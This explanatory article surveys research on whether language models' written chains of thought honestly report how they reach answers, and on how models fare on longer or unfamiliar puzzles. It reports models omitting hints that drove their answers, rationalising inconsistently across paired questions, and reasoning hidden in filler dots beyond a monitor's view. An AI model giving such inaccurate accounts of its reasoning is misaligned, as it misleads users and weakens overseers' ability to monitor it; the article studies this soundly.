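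A chain that omits a hint may still be accurate in what it does include. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many omissions make a chain incomplete, not unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that influenced a network. They repeated the hint test on three small models, which left out the hint at least 80 percent of the time. Then they sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would mention it:

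faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n responses. With the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. This shows that the model can mention the hint, but it is weak evidence that its written reasoning is mostly faithful. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its responses would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. A user also normally sees only one response. When the hint was in the metadata or was a set of black squares beside an option, extra attempts hardly raised the figure.

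How much an omission matters depends on what the model left out. An explanation need not mention that the model relied on English grammar. But leaving out the postcode that decided a loan application would mislead the applicant, even if every sentence in the explanation were true.

### Asking the question both ways

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for inaccurate accounts of reasoning in answers to ordinary questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

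In one pair of questions, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no and explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might look reasonable alone, but the model relied in the first on the kind of comparison it rejected in the second.

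Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, for example, if it answered no all ten times to one and five times to the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across similar questions, and its errors had to follow that lean. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49 percent. The rate was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

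Rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts, so its written reasoning could still reflect how it reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this but think that models more often lean towards an answer first and then find a justification. Some models gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which date supported the answer they were leaning towards. Probes could also partly detect the lean in the network before the reasoning began. This is suggestive, though the researchers didn't change the lean to see whether the arguments changed with it.

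The researchers also found that, on hard maths problems, models sometimes reached a correct answer through a plainly illogical step that they presented as rigorous. When the researchers showed a model the same step separately, it classified the step as illogical.

A consistent model can still misreport how it works. A model that added numbers by two parallel paths but said it carried the 1 would pass a test with paired questions, because it would get the same sum whichever number came first. This helps explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could look almost perfectly faithful in Arcuschin and colleagues' test and mostly unfaithful in Anthropic's. The two figures also have different denominators. Arcuschin and colleagues' 0.04 percent is a share of all pairs, including the many that the model could answer correctly, while Anthropic's 25 percent is a share of cases in which the model used a hint.

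### Deleting steps

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by altering the chain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model probably wrote the rest of the chain post hoc, after it had settled on a conclusion.

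They warned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model that had compared positions on an internal line might write that Cy is furthest down the line, which would be true even though the model wrote it too late to affect the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports the warning. When models had a strong prior belief about a question, they mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, but unfaithful chains were more common when the belief was weak.

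Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. They call a step necessary if deleting it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it sees only that step. Their score combines how often each happens:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

On school maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.86, because 87.5 percent of its steps were necessary and only 1.7 percent were sufficient. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, only 0.1 percent of its steps were necessary. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered medical questions, deleting a step changed its answer less than 2 percent of the time.

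Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like this decorative, but good reasoning can also get a low score. If three symptoms each point to the same disease, a careful doctor won't change her diagnosis because someone crosses one out. But when a conclusion about who is taller depends on a series of height comparisons, it no longer follows if one is removed. One of their experiments fits this explanation. Three models with supposedly decorative reasoning changed their answers after 3 to 18 percent of deletions when each review had a single cue, and after 28 to 35 percent when reviews had conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story.

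The method also covers only the text a company's interface returns. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. Some of the sentences that Basu and Chakraborty deleted may therefore come from an explanation the model wrote after its hidden reasoning.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to allow for redundancy. They slightly changed the numbers in one step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, so that the step had less support from its neighbours. The score averages the two effects:

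score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 95 to 93 percent when the earlier steps are intact, and having the correct version of the step raises confidence from 10 to 50 percent when the earlier steps are wrong. The score is the average of the two changes, ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21, so the step counts as important even though changing it has little effect when the earlier steps are intact.

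In most of the models, about 30 to 60 percent of steps on a standard set of maths problems scored 0.005 or less, meaning that they changed the model's confidence by an average of at most half a percentage point. Many of these steps were intermediate calculations, and some were self-checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model gave the wrong answer despite the check.

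A low score doesn't always mean that a step was useless, because the researchers asked for the answer immediately after the step. The first line of a long calculation could guide everything that follows without immediately raising the model's confidence in the answer. But when Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps all at once, performance barely suffered, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly damaged it. They then trained a model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on chains shortened in this way. The average length of its chains fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88 percent. At least for that model, much of the original text seems to have been unnecessary.

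### Following an error or fixing it

Researchers can also put a mistake into the chain. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, point out the error and correct it, or silently continue as if the step had been right.

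Gemma 2 9B followed the error in 3.9 percent of cases on school maths, 22.3 percent on a general knowledge exam and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without tampering was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent respectively, so it depended more on the text on tests where it was less accurate. When Jia and Mu made the same kind of numerical change in harder arithmetic problems as in school maths, the model followed the error 64.5 percent of the time, about 16 times as often. The types of error differed between the first three tests, but this result suggests that those differences probably don't explain the whole pattern.

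The model's weakness on hard tasks, though, could make it more dependent on the text, and could also make it worse at detecting errors there. Similarly, someone who copies a mistake from her notes may depend on them heavily or may just be careless.

A model's recovery from an error is even harder to interpret. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school maths problems, some with errors such as "9 × 4 = 15". Small models lost 50 to 60 percent of their accuracy, and large ones lost far less. A large model may have ignored the written step, or it may have detected the error and recalculated the product. The second would be evidence that it uses the text with some care. A test that treats every unchanged answer as a sign that the written reasoning had no effect would count this checking against the model.

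Jia and Mu tried to separate the two kinds of recovery using a language model as judge. The judge classified from 4 to 89 percent of recoveries as silent, depending on its instructions. Two people who read a sample agreed with each other on 97 percent of cases, and they classified more recoveries as silent than the main version of the judge did. They too could judge only from the text, and a model can correct an error without saying so.

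von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found clearer signs of active repair. They interrupted the chains of nine reasoning models with false facts, wrong steps, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered, especially the larger ones, but some of their chains became more than three times as long. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". A model that ignored its chain would have had no reason to write so much more.

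Rewording a correct chain of reasoning did more lasting harm than some of the nonsense did. The new wording kept the content but removed many expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell. So the models depended on the style of their own text as well as its facts.

### Dots and borrowed traces

A model may even benefit from writing meaningless text. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), from New York University, showed that transformers could use strings of dots in place of readable reasoning on some tasks. Each dot gives the network another position for computation, and later positions can use the results through attention. The dots look the same whatever the network computes, so a reader can't learn from them how the model reached its answer.

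*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports the same ability in frontier-scale models, which worked through multi-step problems while processing dots or a count such as "1 2 3 4 5". The researchers recovered intermediate results from the activations at those positions and showed that the positions affected the answer. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore find reasoning that doesn't appear in the text.

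Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested whether readable steps help because of what they mean. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a trace, the record of a run of A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A\* explores the square n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

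where g(n) is the distance travelled to reach the square and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. A program can check every operation in such a trace, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary English.

Some models learned from each maze's own trace, and others from a different maze's trace. The researchers then trained all of them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. The table gives results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on. The last column gives the share of correct paths that came with a fully valid trace, before and after reinforcement learning.

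| Mazes | Traces used in training | Correct paths before | Correct paths after | Valid traces, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Own | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Corridors without loops | Another maze's | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Scattered walls | Own | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Scattered walls | Another maze's | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

A model trained on corridor mazes without traces found only 10 percent of paths, so irrelevant traces helped greatly, and more than correct ones did. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on a consistent pattern in the training data, because models trained on a mixture of correct and irrelevant traces did worse than those trained on either kind alone.

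This is strong evidence that a trace can be useful without making sense, but weaker evidence that models ignore traces that do make sense. A network trained on borrowed traces had to solve mazes some other way because the traces contained no information about those mazes, whereas a network trained on correct traces could have learned to use the traces.

Validity is also different from faithfulness. One bad operation makes a trace invalid, even if the rest led the model to the right path. And an invalid trace could accurately record a flawed search.

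Still, after reinforcement learning on the mazes with scattered walls, the share of mazes for which the model gave a correct path with a valid trace fell from about 46 percent (0.562 × 0.811) to about 39 percent, although the model solved many more mazes. So the training made fully valid solutions rarer, as well as adding new solutions with bad traces.

Trace length was also an unreliable measure of how much work a maze required. A model trained on corridor mazes wrote longer traces for corridor mazes that took A\* more steps to solve, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with scattered walls, the correlation was 0.02.

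### Erasing what a step says

Deleting "Paris is in France" from a chain of thought leaves that fact in the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model instead of the text. They took one sentence from a chain and trained the model until that sentence became less likely, adjusting only weights that are thought to store facts. Then they asked the original question again without letting the model write a chain. If the answer changed, they counted the step as faithful, because the original answer seemed to depend on the information in it.

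The method works only if the erasure is precise. The altered models gave the same answers as before to other questions from the same test at least about 95 percent of the time, and their scores on a general exam barely changed. When erasing a step had no effect, the researchers couldn't tell whether the step was unfaithful, the erasure had failed, or the model had another good route to the answer. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound. People who read the chains often didn't see the steps whose erasure had the most effect as plausible reasons for the answer.

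The model answers without a chain, so the test shows whether the knowledge in a step supports a direct answer, but not what the model does when it needs the chain. The test also doesn't suit the height puzzle, where "Ann is taller than Bo" comes from the prompt, so the model has no stored fact to erase.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for concepts active inside a model both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Removing these shared concepts greatly lowered the probability of the answer, while removing random ones did almost nothing. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of this effect. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average effect 54 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Some concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

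### Why the measures disagree

Zaman and Srivastava applied several tests to the same chains. They replaced each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings and 60 percent in one. Where the answer changed, the chain had affected it. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half the chains they could test by unlearning also contained a step counted as faithful. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, with more chains passing the test with dots and fewer passing the unlearning test.

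Zaman and Srivastava also separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain, and found that chains which never mentioned the hint could still carry part of its influence. They count this in favour of the chains, since it shows that the chains affected the answer. But for a reader it may be the worst case. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided medical argument, and the argument then leads it to the professor's answer, the text has helped cause the answer without showing why the model took that side.

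The tests disagree largely because they measure different things. Deleting a step, corrupting it or replacing the chain with dots shows whether the answer depends on the text. Planting a hint shows whether the text mentions one particular influence. Unlearning the knowledge expressed in the text shows whether the model's direct answer depends on that knowledge. A model can do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others, and only the hint test comes close to checking whether the text accurately reports how the model reached its answer.

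Even when changing a step changes the answer, the model may not be using what the step means. A better test is whether the answer changes in the way the meaning predicts. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's problems, a woman joins nine groups of four other players and meets three of those players twice. The correct chain multiplies 9 by 4 to get 36, then subtracts the 3 repeat meetings to get 33. If someone changes the 36 to 15 and the model answers 12, it has used the written number as a number. If it answers 40, the change has affected the answer, but there is no sign that the model reasoned from the 15. Jia and Mu have some evidence that models use the meaning of inserted text, because continuations that ended in a wrong answer repeated more of the inserted wording than those that ignored it.

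### When a model can't manage without the text

The best argument for trusting written reasoning applies to problems that a model can't solve without writing out its work. If a problem takes too many successive steps for one pass through the network, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text must contain some of the reasoning that led to the answer.

Anthropic also says the questions in its own hint experiment weren't hard enough to require a chain, so the models could leave their real reasons out. On harder tasks, it suggests, they might have to write them down. Jia and Mu's results fit this argument, since Gemma followed written errors much more often on tasks that were difficult for it. Basu and Chakraborty's results fit it too. They found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 2 percent of school maths problems when told to answer directly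 and 96 percent with a chain.

Kimi's results also show the limits of the argument, because deleting a single step changed the model's answer only about 1 percent of the time. Its answers depended on writing out some reasoning but rarely on any particular sentence, a pattern Basu and Chakraborty call scaffolding. Some steps may have repeated others, or the model may have been able to fill in the missing step.

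The argument from necessity is about long sequences of dependent steps, such as a series of height comparisons in which each uses the result of the one before. Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to be evidence against the argument. But a question can be hard because it requires obscure knowledge, and such a question may need very few steps.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, it needs to write only the steps it can't do silently. It might have to write out a long calculation of an applicant's debts and still not mention that the postcode decided which debts it counted. Some models can also do more hidden work while writing dots than a reader would expect. And the range of problems that require written steps is probably shrinking, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model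 lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

A model's chain of thought can still reveal a great deal even when it leaves things out. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, looking for misbehaviour in the chain of thought can be far more effective than looking only at the model's actions and final answers. However, finding no sign of misbehaviour in the chain doesn't prove that none occurred.

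### Whether training makes chains more faithful

Anthropic tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's written reasoning more faithful, since a model that has to solve hard problems should learn to make better use of its chain of thought. It trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems with rewards for correct answers. At first, Claude became more likely to mention hints, by 63 percent in relative terms on one test and 41 percent on another. The rates then levelled off at 28 and 20 percent of cases, and much more training made no difference.

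Basu and Chakraborty are more optimistic. In their tests, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, both trained with reinforcement learning, depended on individual steps far more than most other models did. They attribute the difference to this training, but the comparison is shaky. For example, xAI hasn't said how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, so they place it among models without such training because of how it behaves, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also cite an experiment by Han and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

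These results can be consistent if training makes a model rely more on its written reasoning without making that reasoning a more accurate report of how it reached its answer. A reward for the right answer doesn't depend on whether the model mentions a hint, and in Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments it didn't depend on whether the search was valid. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to be faithful.

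Asking a model for better explanations doesn't seem to make its written reasoning much more faithful. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the share of steps that were necessary rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent.

### Is it thinking?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop describing a model's written reasoning as thoughts. They prefer the term "intermediate tokens". They accept that the tokens improve accuracy and do not object to research on how this happens, but they reject the assumption that users can read the tokens as the model's reasons.

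They suggest that the tokens may work as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes the model more likely to succeed:

P(success given T + A) > P(success given T)

Training teaches the model to produce a suitable A for each task, but the formula doesn't require A to make sense to people. This fits Kambhampati's retrieval hypothesis but doesn't rule out reasoning. A correct intermediate result is also extra text that makes success more likely, and it may help because it is correct.

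Their best-controlled evidence comes from networks trained only on maze notation. A model trained on ordinary text, by contrast, has learned how "36" and "taller than" connect with other expressions, and it would be surprising if it stopped using those connections whenever it wrote a chain of thought. The group got similar results when it trained existing language models on incorrect traces, but this again shows what models can learn to do with incorrect traces, without showing how they use correct ones.

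The group's case is stronger on trust. In one of its experiments, people who couldn't check a model's answers themselves saw them either alone, with the reasoning, or with a summary of it. Seeing the reasoning made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. In another experiment, DeepSeek R1's long traces were the most useful for training a smaller model, but people rated them the least interpretable. Developers may have to produce one text to help the model and another to help the user.

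Companies already do something like this when they show users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. After one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, the company released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. Mathematicians can use the summary to follow the proof, but they can't use it to test whether the model's own text shows how it found the proof.

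## Do models keep following the rules on longer or unfamiliar problems?

Testers can learn something about how a model reaches its answers by choosing questions carefully, even if they can't see its computation or trust its account of it. In a height puzzle, transitivity works for three people or three hundred, but a shortcut such as naming the last person mentioned soon fails. A model that keeps solving puzzles much longer or stranger than the ones it trained on probably isn't using that kind of shortcut.

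Familiar questions can't show whether a model keeps following the rules on longer or unfamiliar problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 27 percent relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. They give the example of school exams that ban calculators. These exams use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

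In 2024, the benchmark GSM-Symbolic addressed the related problem that models might have seen the test questions during training. As Nwadike and colleagues explain, it replaced a fixed set of school maths questions with many controlled variants. Small changes that should have made no difference, such as adding an irrelevant phrase, could considerably lower the accuracy of the models of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still used.

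Failure on a hard variant of a problem is more difficult to interpret than success. Someone who understands long multiplication will probably still make a mistake when multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it performs the same number of successive operations on a long problem as on a short one, though each layer can do many operations in parallel. Theorists compare transformers with a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed number of layers for inputs of any length, and their gates can check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. The number of gates may grow with the input's length, but no faster than some fixed power of it. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without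 a chain of thought inside this class.

One pass through a fixed network can do plenty of useful work, including counting and adding long numbers. It can also use the shortcut of finding the one person whom the premises never describe as taller than someone else, because it can check every name at once. To follow a chain of comparisons in shuffled order, however, the solver has to use each premise to work out which one to look for next. Theorists think that problems like this need more layers as the chain grows. If they are right, one pass can run the shortcut on a line of any length but can't link the premises one by one once the line gets too long.

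This limit doesn't show where a particular model will fail. A network with a hundred layers might follow a chain of ten or twenty comparisons without writing out the steps.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, at least in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that an idealised transformer that can write t(n) tokens before answering a question of length n can imitate t(n) steps of a Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including which way the head moved. The transformer adds up the earlier movements to find the head's current position, then looks back for what the machine last wrote there.

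The number of steps determines how much this adds. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that if that number can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their length. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine.

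These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They also assume that the transformer never writes a wrong step, which isn't guaranteed for any real model.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones change places by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges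 stacks of blocks.

The number of moves grows much faster in the Tower of Hanoi than in Checker Jumping. With n disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. Checker Jumping with n checkers of each colour takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed every time.

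Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The number of moves did not reliably predict difficulty across puzzles. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and usually broke a rule by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer examples. River Crossing may also be harder because the solver has more moves to choose from. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) lists the number of available moves among the properties that limit what such networks can learn, along with solution length and how local each change is.

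Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for solving the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out, but they failed at about the same number of disks as without it. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, which the researchers take as a sign that the problem is general. But the Checker Jumping pseudocode was much less helpful. It described a search that tries each legal move and backs up when it gets stuck, which could take far more steps to carry out than the solution itself. The Tower of Hanoi result is therefore better evidence that the models had trouble following a procedure they had been given.

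### Too long to write, or impossible to solve

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. Its best objection is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but they point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

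Lawsen also argues that models ran out of room to write their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it, so output length wasn't the main obstacle there either.

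Lawsen accepts that failures came well before the limit and suggests that models stopped early. In another person's replication, one model's output included a statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, but it would leave a list that was unfinished and still correct. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves in the lists, and on the eight-disk puzzle the first typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

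Lawsen asked models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, so they didn't have to list all 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, although the sample was small. The models could evidently state the rule, but this doesn't show that they could apply it, because a computer would carry out the program. They could also have memorised the program from textbooks, since it is well known.

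Newer models do better. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including sudoku and Rubik's Cube, at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of the problems and was the only model to solve the logic puzzles at every level up to the sixth. But average success fell sharply between the third and fourth levels, and the models' strengths were uneven across puzzles. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube problems, yet it failed at early levels of some other puzzles.

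Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, though he said it "would be interesting to revisit those results". Utsho and colleagues' work on GPT-5 Pro can't settle this, because that model is older than GPT-5.5. A proper test would also have to show whether the point of failure has disappeared or only moved to larger puzzles. Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks Apple had found the models' "inference horizon", would expect it to have moved.

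### How small errors add up

Even a model that knows the rule will fail on a long enough puzzle if it sometimes slips. Suppose it gets each move right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. It completes a puzzle of L moves with probability

P(success) = pᴸ

The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves. A model with 99.9 percent accuracy per move would finish it about 36 percent of the time, and one with 99.99 percent accuracy about 90 percent of the time.

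| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

If a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, adding four disks to the tower cuts the same model's success rate from 77 percent to under 2 percent, because the puzzle becomes 16 times as long. Making errors ten times rarer lets a model solve puzzles about ten times as long, which adds only three or four disks.

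A collapse in whole-task accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the rule. For the Tower of Hanoi, the formula above, which Utsho and colleagues also give, produces a steep fall even when the model follows the right rule with only occasional slips. This matters for how they interpret their results, because they expected performance to fall gradually if models followed an algorithm and abruptly if models relied on pattern matching.

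But Apple's results don't fit the simplest version of this explanation. If Claude's first error with eight disks came at around move 45 on average, its error rate was about 1 in 45 moves. At that rate, it would have failed about half of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved almost all of them. With 12 disks, it sometimes made its first mistake before move 50, even though it got past move 100 with ten. The chance of a mistake seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle, even early in the solution.

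Randomness in choosing tokens didn't cause the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek R1 always pick its most probable token, it failed at about the same problem sizes or slightly smaller ones.

### Telling a slip from a missing rule

If errors are independent slips, they should be spread fairly evenly over the moves and differ from one attempt to the next. If the model is missing part of the rule, it should keep making the same mistake in the same place. A tester can distinguish the two by giving the model a correct position, asking for one move, and repeating the question many times.

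Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the best strategy for a puzzle and asked for each move in a separate conversation that showed only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread evenly across the moves. With up to 12 disks, its error rate on any single move was at most about 8 percent.

An error rate of 8 percent would ruin a solution of 1,023 moves, but voting can correct most of the errors. If the model answers each question 11 times and its errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 0.01 percent of the time, and the model will finish the ten-disk puzzle about 92 percent of the time. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues (2025) with a breakthrough on the Tower of Hanoi that used a similar method with voting. For this puzzle at least, the models seem to have had a usable rule but applied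 it unreliably.

Checker Jumping gave a different result. Most moves produced almost no errors, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15. Adding more votes can't correct these moves, because the majority is wrong. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so they weren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

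This looks like a rule with gaps that could depend on where the model started. GPT-5.2 could often make a hard move correctly if it started a few moves earlier and worked its way to the difficult position. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had models predict the next eight moves whenever their votes on a single move disagreed, and combined predictions that began at different positions. This way, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, in 76 percent of runs. Voting on isolated moves had stopped working on smaller puzzles.

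A model can therefore have the right rule available and still fail to use it in certain positions, and these failures are neither random nor permanent. The formula for accumulated error assumes that no such patterns exist. It also leaves out the effect of a model reading its own earlier text. Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2 was much more likely to continue correctly when its first predicted move was right. They cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who think models do worse after seeing their own mistakes.

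### New combinations of familiar steps

A problem can also be unfamiliar without being longer, for example if it combines known steps in a new way. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) tested models on such combinations. Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what large models were trained on, so the researchers trained small models from scratch on an artificial task.

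The task had two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write the intermediate string before the answer.

The models were right every time on combinations they had been trained on. When they were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, they were right 0.01 percent of the time, like someone who can double a number and add three, in either order, but can't double twice. They always produced the correct intermediate string but then got the second step wrong.

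In another test, the models had been trained only to replace the letters and then move the first one to the end, and had to do these steps in the opposite order. Their written reasoning was always wrong even though their answers were always right, evidently because they wrote the steps in the order they were trained on. That still led to the right answers because the order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way).

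This is good evidence that a model can produce neat steps without having learned a general rule for combining operations, but weaker evidence about models with broader training. Training on only three combinations does little to push a network towards a general rule, whereas Lake and Baroni's network, which was trained on a long series of different grammars, did learn to recombine. Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure in two larger pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, but those models also had to learn the artificial task from a narrow set of examples.

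The failure was also easy to fix. The models quickly learned the missing combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015 percent of the data in further training. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that models depend on patterns in their training data. But the models could then apply the combination to strings they hadn't seen it applied to, so they must have been reusing operations they already had. Before the extra training, they seem to have lacked a tendency to combine those operations freely.

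Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four.

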